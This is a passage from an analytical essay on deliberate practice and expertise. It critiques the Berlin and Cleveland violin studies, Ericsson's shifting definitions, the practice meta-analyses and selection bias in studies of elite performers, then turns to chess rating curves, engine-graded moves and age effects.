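Macnamara and Maitra suspected that the Berlin interviewers had influenced the students' answers. The interviewers had told the students the study's purpose beforehand and apparently knew which group each student belonged to. An interviewer who expects a future soloist to have practised more can easily prompt a higher estimate without meaning to. In the new study, the interviewers did not know the students' groups, and the students knew neither the study's purpose nor that there were groups.

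The statistics also had flaws. The Berlin researchers first compared the best violinists with the good ones, then merged those two groups and compared them with the future teachers. They never tested whether the good violinists alone had practised more than the future teachers, and the first comparison used a method that made a significant result slightly easier to obtain. Macnamara and Maitra analysed all three groups together, and registered their methods and planned analyses before seeing the data.

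Recruiting the 39 violinists, 13 in each group, took over four years. Professors at the Cleveland Institute of Music nominated the best and the good violinists, and the less accomplished group came from the neighbouring Case Western Reserve University. The table gives the average hours of practice each group had accumulated by age 18.

| Group | Berlin, practice alone | Cleveland, practice alone | Cleveland, teacher-designed practice |
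|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 | 6,251 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 | 6,821 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 | 2,799 |

The less accomplished violinists had again practised far less than the other two groups, but the order of those two groups did not replicate. The good violinists had practised more on average than the best, though the difference was not statistically significant, and most of the best had practised less than the good group's average. At the time of the study, the best violinists were practising 22.7 hours a week and the good ones 30.7, a statistically significant difference.

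Practice alone explained 26 per cent of the variance in skill, compared with 48 per cent in Berlin. A quarter is still a lot, and close to what the pooled studies of music show, but it is too little to support the claim that practice *largely* accounts for the differences.

With only 39 violinists, the Cleveland study's estimates are imprecise. The estimate of 26 per cent is very imprecise, with an interval from 3 to 44. The figures are also compatible with the best violinists having practised anything from about 5,200 hours less than the good ones to about 2,000 hours more. Berlin's gap of 2,109 hours falls just outside that range, so the study gives good reason to doubt the original result, but it doesn't establish that the best violinists practise no more than the good ones.

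The two samples may also have differed in skill. The best violinists in Cleveland had successfully entered 13.3 competitions on average, compared with 2.9 for those in Berlin. Macnamara and Maitra suggest that the Cleveland students may have been better overall, and that differences in practice may matter less near the top. If so, the Berlin result would still hold for the Berlin students but would apply less well to stronger players, even though Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer had made their claim about elite performers in particular.

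### What counts as deliberate practice

The last column of the table concerns a dispute about the definition of deliberate practice. The 1993 paper defines it as activities a teacher designs for a student to do between lessons, but the researchers had asked the students only about solitary practice, whoever designed it. Macnamara and Maitra asked about both and found that the definition made little difference. Hours of teacher-designed practice explained 23 per cent of the variance in skill, about the same as solitary practice, and students who did a lot of one usually did a lot of the other. The students rated teacher-designed practice as slightly but significantly less relevant to their improvement, at 9.38 against 9.87 for solitary practice.

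Macnamara and Maitra also collected Ericsson's definitions over the years. Those from 1996, 2000 and 2015 require a teacher for deliberate practice, while those from 1998 and 2007 let performers design it themselves. They find it suspicious that the strict version appears when Ericsson wants to exclude unfavourable studies. For example, Ericsson and colleagues once described Scrabble players' solitary study as meeting the criteria for deliberate practice, but Ericsson later rejected the same study because its activities violated the original definition.

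Ericsson answered these charges in a reply to Macnamara and her colleague David Hambrick, who had made them in a separate commentary. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, lists five criteria that he traces to the 1993 paper:

- The task has a clear goal that the learner understands.
- The learner can perform the task alone.
- Each attempt brings immediate feedback that the learner can act on.
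- The learner can repeat the same task or similar ones.
- A teacher gives individual instruction and guidance.

Practice that meets only the first four criteria, such as the Scrabble players', is "purposeful practice", a term Ericsson introduced later. Just playing matches or doing one's job is "naive practice". Ericsson says that in their earlier statement about the Scrabble players, he and his colleagues meant "some of the criteria".

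Ericsson defends the phrase "by teachers or the performers themselves" by saying that "or" here means "and/or". But that reading still lets the performer design the practice alone, which the strict definition rules out. He is more convincing on how students develop. Beginners need step-by-step direction, whereas a master teacher gives an advanced student only a broad goal, such as more emphasis in one passage, and the student works out the exercises. The Cleveland numbers fit this account. Teacher-designed practice made up about 70 per cent of the violinists' solo practice hours up to age 18, but under half by the time of the study.

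The reply also explains why hours may be the wrong measure. Ericsson describes videotapes of young piano students who practised alone under a teacher's supervision and did not improve. They weren't concentrating on the assigned goal and kept repeating the same sequence of keys. On a questionnaire, their hours would look like anyone else's. A good teacher and hard work also won't help if the field has no real skill to teach. Ericsson's example is a diligent student of Tarot cards, whose predictions will not become more accurate.

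### Arrested development

Ericsson's explanation of plateaus draws on an account of how musicians improve. According to Ericsson and Harwell, an improving musician relies on three mental representations: the sound she wants, the way to produce it, and the sound she is making. She compares the sound she is making with the one she wants, works out how to correct any difference and tries again. Once the two match, her teacher sets a harder goal, and she learns to hear faults she could not hear before.

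Most people learning an everyday skill such as typing aim to make it automatic. Once a pianist can play a piece without thinking, she stops comparing what she hears with what she wants, so she doesn't notice what to correct. She can play it another thousand times without improving. Ericsson called this arrested development when it happens to people on the way to expertise, or to experts who stop pushing themselves. In his view, performers can avoid a plateau by continually seeking tasks slightly beyond their present ability.

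In support, Ericsson and Harwell note that experts can describe their thoughts while they plan and evaluate a performance, and that after a brief look at a challenging situation they recall more of it than less accomplished people do. This suggests that experts don't perform entirely by habit. It is much weaker evidence that habit stops other people from improving, since experts may be able to describe more just because they know more.

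Steady improvement in people who have long since made a task automatic would count against Ericsson's account. Crossman's cigar makers may be an example. They were doing their jobs, which is naive practice in Ericsson's terms. Their curve is weak evidence, but if automatic performance stops improving, it's hard to explain why their times were still falling after ten million cigars.

Stronger evidence against the automaticity explanation would come from performers who keep attempting harder tasks, with full concentration, good feedback and an expert teacher, yet don't improve for years, well before age could explain it. Researchers could also take violinists whose playing has not improved for five years and randomly assign half of them to demanding new exercises, while the others spend the same number of hours on pieces they already play comfortably. Judges who don't know which group each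 violinist was in would score recordings made before and after. If neither group improved, automaticity was probably not what had been holding them back.

The test would be fair only if someone rated the quality of the practice before hearing the results. Otherwise a defender of the theory could explain any failure by saying that the violinists had not really concentrated, as Ericsson says of the piano students, though in that case videotapes supported the explanation. The Berlin and Cleveland studies can't replace such an experiment, because both assessed each violinist's skill only once.

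## How much practice explains: the meta-analyses and their critics

The Berlin and Cleveland studies covered 30 and 39 violinists, too few to settle how closely skill follows practice. Researchers can get a larger sample by pooling the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) was the first formal meta-analysis of deliberate practice. From 9,331 articles, the researchers selected 88 studies that had estimated people's accumulated practice and measured their performance. These studies supplied 157 correlations from 11,135 people, and only ten were negative.

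The three researchers later revised their figures in a *Corrigendum* (2018). The table gives the original shares of variance explained by practice beside the revised ones, which Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) report in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

| Field | People | Original figure | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
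| Sports | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 321 | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 11,135 | 12% | 14% |

They concluded that deliberate practice is important, "but not as important as has been argued". Even in games, practice left about three quarters of the variance unexplained. Talent could account for some of that, but so could the age at which people started, the quality of their practice and measurement error.

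The overall figure of 14 per cent is the least useful in the table. Half of the people were in education studies, mostly university students, and their performance was usually measured by a course grade. A student who already knows some chemistry can study little and still get a good grade, so hours of study in one term will predict grades badly even if studying works. The figure for professions comes from a few hundred people in jobs as different as selling insurance and refereeing soccer.

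Practice explained more of the variation in performance in predictable activities such as running (24 per cent) than in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency (4 per cent). It also explained 20 per cent when researchers interviewed people about their past practice, but only 5 per cent when people logged their practice as they did it. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald suggest that accurate records might therefore show a weaker link than their averages do. That doesn't follow. Nobody has logged an expert's practice from childhood, so the logs must cover much shorter periods, such as a university term, and a few months of practice should predict skill less well than a lifetime's total.

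### One per cent among elite athletes

Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick (2016), in *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports*, then analysed 34 studies of sport alone, covering 2,765 athletes. Practice again explained 18 per cent of the variance in performance overall. It explained 19 per cent among adults who competed at state level or below, 29 per cent in samples that mixed these athletes with better ones, and 1 per cent among athletes at national level and above.

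The last figure conflicts with the 1993 violin paper's claim that differences "even among elite performers" are closely related to deliberate practice. But the figure is very imprecise. It comes from six correlations and 228 athletes, and the reported p value of 0.50 implies that the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.4. At 0.4, practice would explain 16 per cent of the variance.

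Ericsson and Harwell add that a low figure should be expected in a group this select. Because elite athletes are all very good, their results differ much less than those of a mixed group, and a correlation shrinks when the range of results shrinks. If practice and performance correlate at 0.54 in a mixed group, the actual average, and performance varies half as much among the elite, the standard formula for restricted range predicts a correlation of about 0.3 among the elite. Practice would then explain 9 per cent of the variance instead of 29, even if training helped every athlete exactly as much as before.

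Hambrick and colleagues accept that restricted range must lower the figure, but reply that Ericsson himself made the claim about elite performers. Their reply is fair, and the result is evidence against the 1993 claim, but it gives no reason to think that an Olympic swimmer gains little from training.

The sports data are also relevant to the idea that late starters cannot catch up. Across 24 comparisons, the more skilled athletes had started their sport about six weeks later on average than the less skilled ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

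Ericsson (2016) objected that the analysis had counted "virtually any type of sport-specific activity" as deliberate practice, including playing matches and watching games on television. Ericsson and Harwell show how this could hide a real relationship between practice and performance. In one of the studies, international athletes had spent eight times as many hours as state-level athletes on individual instruction with a coach, while the state-level athletes had spent nearly twice as many hours watching their sport on television. Adding these hours together partly obscures the difference in coaching.

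In their reply, *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016), Macnamara's team accused Ericsson of "contradictions, omissions, and errors". Their original paper already had a better answer. When they left out the ten correlations that mixed practice with competition or play, practice still explained 17 per cent of the variance, and solitary practice explained 22 per cent. Ericsson was right about some of the studies, but removing them barely changes the average.

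### Ericsson's own selection

Three years later, Ericsson and Harwell applied stricter criteria to the 2014 data. They required a reproducible measure of performance, such as tournament results, which ruled out course grades and coaches' opinions. The practice also had to target the skill that the researchers tested. Studies of sight-reading, for instance, fail this requirement because most pianists practise pieces for performance. In one study, hours of practice correlated at only 0.32 with sight-reading skill, while hours spent accompanying other musicians correlated at 0.63. Finally, people had to have practised alone or under individual supervision, so team training did not count.

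Only 14 correlations remained, five each from games and sports, three from music and one from a spelling competition. Their average was 0.54, so practice explained 29 per cent of the variance, about twice the revised overall figure. Ericsson and Harwell then corrected for unreliable measurement, which raised the 29 per cent to 61 per cent.

Hambrick and colleagues objected to the choice of studies. In 2014 Ericsson had rejected 87 of the 88 studies in the meta-analysis because they did not measure deliberate practice. In 2019 he and Harwell labelled eight of the correlations they kept as deliberate practice, and seven of those came from studies he had rejected. He had earlier required a teacher to supervise all or most of the practice, but a study now qualified if its practice estimates included individual sessions with a teacher or coach.

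The criteria are sensible, since nursing students' attendance at lectures is poor evidence of the value of piano practice. But Ericsson and Harwell chose them after the correlations were public, so a preference for strong results may have influenced some borderline decisions. The interval around their estimate is also wide, from 19 to 40 per cent before any correction, because they included so few studies.

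Their results also give little support to the strict definition of deliberate practice. Practice guided by a teacher correlated with performance at 0.56 and self-directed practice at 0.51, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The earlier results for the Cleveland violinists were similar.

### Correcting for bad memory

Ericsson and Harwell's jump from 29 to 61 per cent comes entirely from the correction. A violinist who estimates her childhood practice at 9,000 hours this year might say 7,000 if someone asked again next year. Random errors like this blur the link between practice and skill, so the correlation that researchers observe is lower than the true one. The reliability of a measure is, roughly, the correlation between two separate attempts to measure the same thing. The standard correction is

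r_true = r_observed / √(reliability of practice × reliability of performance).

In the original 2014 figures, practice and performance in music correlated at 0.46, so practice explained 21 per cent of the variance. Correcting the same data for measurement error raises that share by an amount that depends on how reliable the two measures are assumed to be. If both have a reliability of 0.70, the corrected correlation is 0.46/0.70, or 0.66, and practice explains 43 per cent. If both reliabilities are 0.90, it explains 26 per cent.

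Ericsson and Harwell assumed a reliability of 0.80 for performance and 0.60 for practice in their own estimate. Musicians' and chess players' estimates of their current practice correlate with their diaries at 0.60 to 0.74, and memories of practice fifteen or twenty years ago must be less reliable. Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had previously put the reliability of lifetime estimates between 0.7 and 0.8. The table shows how much the result depends on the reliability assumed.

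| Analysis | As measured | Both reliabilities 0.80 | Both reliabilities 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields, 2014 (revised) | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Sports, 2016 (revised) | 20% | 32% | 41% |
| Ericsson and Harwell, 2019 | 29% | 46% | 60% |

Ericsson and Harwell's low figure for how reliably people remember their practice is plausible, but the correction formula also assumes that the errors are random. Successful violinists who believe that hard work made them successful may remember more practice than they did. An interviewer who knows which students are the stars can have the same effect, as may have happened in Berlin. Such errors raise the observed correlation, and the correction then magnifies the mistake. Anyone who says practice explains most of the differences in skill has to assume both that people remember their practice badly and that better performers don't overestimate it more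 than others do.

### Why none of these figures measures the return to practice

If everyone in a sample had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain 0 per cent of the differences between them, even though they would all be beginners without it. The two sides do not disagree about this, and Hambrick and colleagues call it uncontroversial that training can produce massive gains.

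Less extreme samples have the same problem. Suppose that every chess player gains 50 rating points from each 1,000 hours of practice, and that differences in talent, unrelated to practice, give ratings a standard deviation of 200 points. In an open club where hours of practice have a standard deviation of 4,000, practice also spreads the ratings by 200 points, so it explains half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). In a national squad whose members have all practised a great deal, the standard deviation might be 1,000 hours. Practice then spreads the ratings by only 50 points and explains 2,500/(2,500 + 40,000), or 6 per cent, of the variance, even though each hour adds as much to a player's rating as it does in the club.

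The correlation between practice and skill can be negative even when practice helps everyone. Suppose a fast learner reaches a rating of 2000 in 2,000 hours and then quits, while a slow learner needs 8,000 hours to reach 1800. The player with less practice is better, although both improved with every hour.

Practice also may not cause all of the variance in skill that it explains. The psychologist Robert Sternberg suggested that practice may correlate with success partly because "we stop doing what we do not do well". In support of this, a large twin study by Miriam Mosing, Fredrik Ullén and their colleagues found that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variance in how much people had practised music. If some of the same genes also make people more musical, the correlation between practice and skill will overstate how much practice improves skill.

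The most telling evidence about very long practice comes from Ralf Krampe and Ericsson's comparison of pianists. Expert pianists aged 52 to 68 had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours, and young experts for 17,927. On tasks representative of musical performance, older pianists who still practised 10 to 15 hours a week did as well as the young ones but no better, despite the extra 40,000 hours. Practice over the last ten years predicted performance better than the lifetime total did.

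Ericsson and Harwell say that since leaving the academy, the older pianists had mostly been maintaining their skill between concerts and teaching rather than trying to improve it. Ageing could also have cancelled out any gains, or the pianists may have been close to a real limit. Comparing two age groups can't separate these explanations, but it does show that lifetime hours are a poor predictor, because the total treats an hour at age 20 the same as an hour of maintenance at 60.

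### Do the very best practise less?

Hambrick and Macnamara later worked with Arne Güllich and Michael Barth on *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (*Science*, December 2025). They reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top international performers, including Olympic athletes, Nobel laureates, composers and chess players. They argue that the best adults in the world practised their own discipline less in their early years than those who ranked just below them.

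They also found that outstanding young performers and outstanding adults are nearly 90 per cent different people. That percentage is a share of everyone in either group. Of every 100 athletes who compete internationally as juniors, 18 go on to do so as seniors, and these 18 make up 28 per cent of senior internationals. So for every 100 juniors there are about 64 seniors. Counting the 18 only once gives 146 people, of whom 12 per cent belong to both groups.

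Early and late success can be strongly linked even if the top performers at each age are mostly different people. *Why the tails come apart*, an essay about extreme scores, explains that the people who score highest on a predictor seldom have the most extreme outcomes. Thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player but do not play in the NBA. If early and adult performance followed bell curves and had a very strong correlation of 0.7, the top 1 per cent at each age would still be about 85 per cent different people. Güllich and colleagues themselves report that the odds of competing internationally as an adult are 49 times higher for junior internationals than for other young athletes. Most senior internationals come from among those other athletes only because they make up more than 99 per cent of the total.

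Comparisons among top performers gave more surprising results. World-class athletes had started their main sport later than national-class athletes, practised it less and done more of other sports, on average two others over nine years. In one study that Hambrick and colleagues describe, 83 medallists at Olympic Games or world championships had spent 948 fewer hours on their main sport by the age of 18 than 83 athletes without medals, matched for sport, age and sex. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had ranked lower for citations early in their careers than 1,595 nominees who did not win.

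Chess players who reached the world's top three had a peak rating 48 points higher than those who reached only fourth to tenth place, but at age 14 they had been rated 62 points lower. The two groups had only 15 and nine players. If these players' ratings at 14 had a standard deviation of 100 points, a gap of up to about 87 points could easily arise by chance, so the chess result adds very little support.

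Güllich and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Children who try several disciplines may be more likely to find the one that suits them, may become better at learning, and may be less likely to get injured or burn out. They recommend that a youth soccer coach, for example, encourage players to spend two sessions a week on another sport.

### The selection-bias objection

Within days of the review's publication, Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether its results came from "conditioning on a collider", and added that short players seem to do well in the NBA. A collider is a variable that two others both influence. For example, height and skill both influence whether a man gets into the NBA. A short man gets in only if he is exceptionally skilled, so short NBA players may be more skilled than tall ones, even though being short is not an advantage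 in basketball. Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions* explains the same effect, also known as Berkson's paradox, using height and jumping ability in volleyball.

The researcher Michel Nivard applied this argument to the review. In a passage quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias*, he argues that in the population as a whole, people who perform better early also tend to perform better as adults, and that "conditioning on elite status reverses the association". Alex Dimakis made the same criticism in a post excerpted on Bubbles, and added that few adult stars were also young stars because ordinary young candidates are so much more numerous.

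An invented group of 1,000 young athletes shows how such a reversal can happen, and when it doesn't.

| | Become world-class | Reach national level | Stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 early stars | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 900 others | 45 | 135 | 720 |

Early stars are four times as likely as other athletes to become world-class. Suppose researchers study a funded squad that includes all 65 world-class athletes but, at national level, only the early stars and a third of the others, chosen by luck. The squad then has 30 early stars and 45 others at national level. Early stars make up 40 per cent of its national-level members but only 31 per cent of its world-class ones, so anyone who looked only at the squad would conclude that early stars are less likely than others to become world-class.

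If the researchers had instead included every athlete who reached at least national level, early stars would make up 31 per cent of the world-class group and 18 per cent of the national one, and early success would again look like an advantage. The reversal appears only because early success helped some athletes get into the sample regardless of what they achieved later. Commenters at The Common Reader noticed this too, and one proposed starting with a defined group of elite adults and looking back at their early records, which would avoid the bias.

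Güllich and colleagues consider whether two statistical artefacts could explain their results, restricted range and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones). They reject both because neither would make early and adult performance negatively related, or give practice opposite effects on junior and senior success. That is reasonable, since a restricted range normally pulls a correlation towards zero and not past it. But it doesn't answer Nivard's objection, because a collider can turn a positive relationship into a negative one.

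The strength of the objection depends on how people got into each dataset. The chess players qualified by their adult ranking alone, so this kind of selection should not have affected them, but there are too few of them to establish much. The Nobel comparison looks more vulnerable. A scientist with a modest early record probably needs an outstanding later discovery to be nominated at all, while one who was famous early may be nominated for a long and solid career. The athletes are hardest to judge. Güllich and colleagues define both groups by adult results, which should protect the comparison, but they draw their samples from many separate studies, some of which may have recruited from squads that favoured early promise.

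A preprint, *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, tests the objection more widely, using simulations and records of chess players and athletes over time. It reports that selection alone can make a useful predictor look weaker or even harmful among the best adults, and that the result depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. Selection can also create false trade-offs. If there are several routes to the top, athletes who got there with little specialised practice usually needed some other advantage, such as unusual talent, a good coach or years of gymnastics. Among champions, those with fewer hours in the main sport will then tend to have more of these other advantages, even if the two are unrelated among children who take up the sport.

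Güllich and colleagues may still be right about early variety. Their results for athletes come from more than 2,000 people at the top two levels, and the three explanations are plausible. But their advice concerns children, almost none of whom will come close to a world championship, and the better young athletes have practised their main sport more and other sports less. Researchers would have to follow a whole intake of twelve-year-olds, including those who give up, to find out whether a footballer of that age should spend two evenings a week on basketball.

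## Chess ratings over a career

Researchers who want to know how long practice keeps helping need records that start early, run for decades and include the people who give up. Chess comes close to providing these, since FIDE's records now span several decades and the moves of many serious games survive from long before that. It is easy to look up when a player stopped gaining points but harder to find out why, because a rating reflects practice, age and the strength of the opposition.

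### Elo's curve

According to Elo, chess players peak on average at about 36, some 120 points above their level at 21 and 63. A 36-year-old with that advantage would score about 67 per cent against the same player at either of the other ages. On these figures, the average player gains eight points a year between 21 and 36, then loses four or five a year until 63. Elo called the decline "steady and unremitting, in most cases", in a passage that Winter reprints.

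Chess players gain most of their rating points early in their careers. Elo wrote in 1973 that a player who reaches master level by 18 can expect to gain about 200 points over the next fifteen years, roughly 150 of them before turning 23. That is about 30 points a year for five years, then about five a year for the next ten. A single loss to a much weaker opponent can lower a rating by 15 points, so a master in their late twenties could be improving at the expected rate without being able to tell.

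Elo at least estimated the peak age from data. Max Euwe, a former world champion, had put it at about 45 and supported this with a list of great players who did well at that age, himself included. Such a list leaves out everyone who had declined by 40. But Elo's own sample was only 36 elite players, as Wiesend (2020) points out in *Researching age-related decline*. Wiesend, a chemist and former club player, merged FIDE's lists up to 2019 into a database of 361,187 players. His curves have a long, flat top, then a gradually steepening decline. Players in FIDE's lists lose about 160 points on average between their peak and the age of 75, close to what Elo's figures would suggest.

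### Rating against games played

Age is a poor measure of practice, since one thirty-year-old may have played 2,000 serious games and another 50. Howard therefore plots ratings against the number of rated games. His main curve averages 223 grandmasters who entered the rating list at 12 or younger and played at least 1,200 games. It rises steeply, then slows and flattens. The curve for international masters who played as many games but never became grandmasters also flattens, but at a lower rating.

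In FIDE's records, players typically come close to their final level after roughly 750 rated games, or about twelve years on the list. This is true of both future world championship contenders and very active players who never become grandmasters, but the levels they reach differ widely. Among everyone who joined the list between 1985 and 2006, the average peak rating was 2756 for players who reached the world's top ten, 2576 for all grandmasters, and 2451 for players with at least 740 games but no grandmaster title. The last group leveled off even though they still had more to learn about chess.

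Playing more did not raise ratings either. The five busiest players between 1985 and 2007 each played over 2,350 rated games, about three times as many as Garry Kasparov, the world's top player for most of that time. Their ratings fluctuated within a range of about 100 points, with no significant upward trend over their last 1,500 games.

However, a tournament game is naive practice in Ericsson's terms, and the records don't cover study at home. Two players with 1,000 games each may differ by thousands of hours of study. The curves also describe an unusual minority. Of the 3,471 players who joined the list in the late 1980s, half had played 109 games or fewer by 2006, and only 220 had played at least 740.

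The start of the curve is less certain than its end. Until 1993 a man needed a rating of 2205 to enter FIDE's list, so many players' records begin after most of their learning is over. *Playing off the curve*, a 2014 study of players who began tournament chess between the ages of 6 and 20, found that ratings at first rose in a straight line or accelerated in every birth cohort from 1970 to 1990. The expected pattern was large gains followed by smaller ones. A power law or a simple exponential fitted to a career from its first tournament would therefore get the beginning wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about using it to describe the later years.

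### Grading moves instead of results

A player's rating depends on whom they beat. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, avoided this dependence by comparing each move with the one a chess engine, a program that analyses positions, would have chosen. Their data covered over 1.6 million moves from more than 24,000 tournament games played between 1890 and 2014. Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* (2020) adds that the engine, Stockfish 8, had an estimated rating above 3200, and that the researchers left out "book moves", which players know by heart.

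Performance rose sharply until the early twenties, peaked at around 35 and then declined, according to a press release on Scimex. *Better than our predecessors* (2020), from Sunde's university, LMU Munich, describes the top of the curve as a plateau that begins in the mid-thirties. The peak is almost the same as Elo's, although the method was completely different.

The sample is narrow despite the large number of moves. It covers 4,294 players, made up of 20 world champions and their opponents, according to Medical Xpress (2020). If every game included a champion, the champions averaged at least 1,200 games each and the opponents fewer than six. The researchers can follow a champion from youth to old age, but most of the opponents appear only briefly.

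### Age, period and birth cohort

A woman born in 1960 may play better in 1995 than in 1985 because she has ten more years of experience, which is an age effect, or because new databases have helped everybody, which is a period effect. If she also plays better at 35 than someone born in 1930 did at that age, her generation may have had better training as children, which would be a cohort effect.

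These three are hard to separate because age is always the current year minus the year of birth. Write the quality of a player's moves as

quality = a·age + p·year + c·(birth year).

Adding 1 to the age slope a, subtracting 1 from the year slope p and adding 1 to the birth-year slope c changes every prediction by age − year + birth year, which is zero. The original and altered models fit any data equally well, but they give different estimates of how much a player gains by getting older. No amount of chess data can determine these straight-line trends without a further assumption. The data can show bends in the age curve and whether its shape differs between generations.

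Strittmatter and his co-authors graded every generation with the same chess engine, so the standard stayed constant. They also observed the same people at different ages, which let them separate changes in how well people play from changes in who was playing. A pure period effect would lift a fifty-year-old in 1995 as much as a twenty-year-old. But they found that the age curve had shifted towards younger ages, and that the shift followed birth cohorts rather than periods. They think later generations gained more experience early on, possibly because of better education and digital training. Performance also improved faster in the 1990s, which looks like a period effect but could equally be due to a generation raised on computers reaching the top.

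The missing assumption also affects the age at which a player peaks. Suppose that ageing alone changes a player's move quality by −0.1 × (age − 35)², so that it peaks at 35, and that new knowledge adds one point a year to everyone's move quality. At 40, ageing lowers the player's move quality by one point a year, which cancels the gain from new knowledge, so it peaks at that age. Their rating still peaks at 35, because their opponents gain the same knowledge. World Chess likewise says that a player can think better at 35 than at 25 and still have a lower rating.

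### Who is left at sixty

An average rating can also fall when nobody gets worse. Suppose a club has 50 players rated 2000 and 50 rated 1600, an average of 1800. If half the stronger players quit, the average drops to 1733. If half the weaker ones quit instead, it rises to 1867.

Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco (2013), in *Does Mental Productivity Decline with Age?*, found that less talented international players tend to leave early in their careers. Wiesend found that stronger German players are more likely than weaker ones to drop out after their peak. Sunde expects dropout to distort the engine-graded curve from about age 50, because players stop when they can no longer compete. If everyone kept playing, the curve would probably fall faster, so he regards the observed curve as an upper bound.

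Researchers who handle these problems differently get different peaks.

| Source | Measure | Peak age |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | Ratings of elite players | About 36 |
| IZA, on Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco | Productivity in international chess | 42 |
| Strittmatter and colleagues | Moves graded by an engine | About 35 |
| Howard | Age at highest rating, players with 800 or more games | About 30 |

Whether ratings peak at age 31 or 36 makes little difference to how well anyone plays. If Elo's curve is roughly a parabola near the top, a player five years from the peak is only 13 points below it. It would take a great many games to tell which age is right.

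### Intelligence, practice and old age

None of these curves explains why players with the same number of games level off at such different ratings. Vaci, Edelsbrunner, Stern and colleagues (2019) examined the role of intelligence in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development throughout the life span*. According to ChessBase's *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*, they followed 90 players from Austria. They had each player's ratings, three intelligence test results and number of games played, which they used to measure practice. The data spanned at least 20 years of a career, Inverse reports.

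Both intelligence and practice helped players acquire and keep skill, and the two interacted. With the same amount of practice, more intelligent players improved faster, peaked higher and held off decline better in old age. Roland Grabner, one of the researchers, told the University of Graz that numerical intelligence helped most in calculating moves, while general visual-spatial thinking hardly mattered.

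An interaction like this undermines attempts to divide skill between talent and practice. Suppose two players start with the same rating, and every 100 games add 20 points to one player's rating and 30 to the other's. After 1,000 games they are 100 points apart. The gap would not exist without both the games and the difference in how fast the players learn, so it can't be split into a part due to each. Vaci and colleagues call trying to divide skill this way futile, and I think they are right for questions about a single career.

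The size of the effect of intelligence is less clear. Across many studies, fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) correlates with chess skill at only about 0.24, which explains 6 per cent of the variance, and among ranked players the correlation is 0.14. An estimate of 0.24 from 90 people would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.43, and interactions are usually harder to estimate than simple correlations. The sample of 90 players makes the interaction plausible but is too small to show how it works at age 70.

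Researchers disagree about the effect of practice in old age. In *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology*, Vaci and Bilalić (2017) reported from German ratings that experts decline in proportion to their earlier rise, but that their decline stabilises in later years. In an earlier paper on the same data, they also found that players who entered more tournaments declined less. Wiesend reanalysed the data and attributes the stabilising decline to the cubic curve the researchers had fitted, which must bend back at some point even if players' ratings do not. None of the 119,785 players had been active for 20 years or more, so most of each lifetime curve was extrapolated. Of the 40,617 players labelled as experts, 28,082 had never reached a rating of 2000, the usual threshold.

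Wiesend then tried a simpler test with 331 FIDE players who were active at both 60 and 70 and were still rated at least 2200 at 70. The most active hundred, with about 530 games each, lost 48 points, while the least active hundred, with about 95 games each, lost 31. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and Wiesend suspects the cause is that FIDE ratings lag behind true strength, so a declining player who seldom plays keeps an outdated rating for longer. Requiring a rating of 2200 at 70 also weakens the test, because it excludes the players who had declined most, whose results would show whether inactivity had harmed them.

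### The top twenty since 1985

Engine grading can also show whether the best players as a group are still getting better. Bilalić and colleagues graded 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021 by three groups: each year's 20 highest-rated players, the 20 best under the age of 20 and the 20 best over 65. Half of the moves were by these players and half by their opponents. The researchers excluded the first ten moves of each game, which top players know from theory, and everything after move 60.

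The fitted curves show uneven improvement that varied between groups, although the abstract says decisions "mostly improved steadily over four decades, irrespective of age". The top players' accuracy was flat from 1985 until the mid or late 1990s, rose until the early 2010s, levelled off and then dipped. The juniors were already improving before the late 1990s, when they jumped ahead, and they too fell back at the end. The over-65s improved only from the mid-2010s. Their early figures rest on a few hundred moves, so the improvement may partly reflect better data.

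The word "steadily" may come from a separate analysis, in which the researchers looked for sudden breaks in the top group's accuracy and found none. But a curve can be flat, rise for fifteen years and flatten again without a sudden break. The paper is inconsistent, since its discussion also says that the best players did not start improving until the mid-1990s. The journal updated two of the graphs in April 2025, but this did not resolve the inconsistency in the text.

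The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Strittmatter and his co-authors found that the share of best moves rose by over 8 per cent between 1995 and 2010. Over the same period, the top 20 improved by only about 2 per cent. Bilalić's team suggests that the samples explain the difference, because the earlier study covered only world champions and their opponents. If champions met stronger opponents over time, that alone would have raised the average.

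The top players' accuracy also correlates at 0.75 with the strength of the best engine available each year. That is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that rose between 1985 and 2021 will correlate. An earlier study described by Bilalić's team gives stronger evidence. In the 1980s, West German players, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who mostly could not. The computers helped only players weaker than the machines. If that holds generally, it would explain why the world's best players had to wait until the late 1990s for engines strong enough to help them.

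### Why the top group levelled off

The plateau in the 2010s is that of the top 20 as a group, not of an individual player. When a top player gets old or retires, a younger one takes their place, so ageing and dropout are unlikely causes. The fact that ratings are relative cannot explain the plateau either, since an engine graded the moves.

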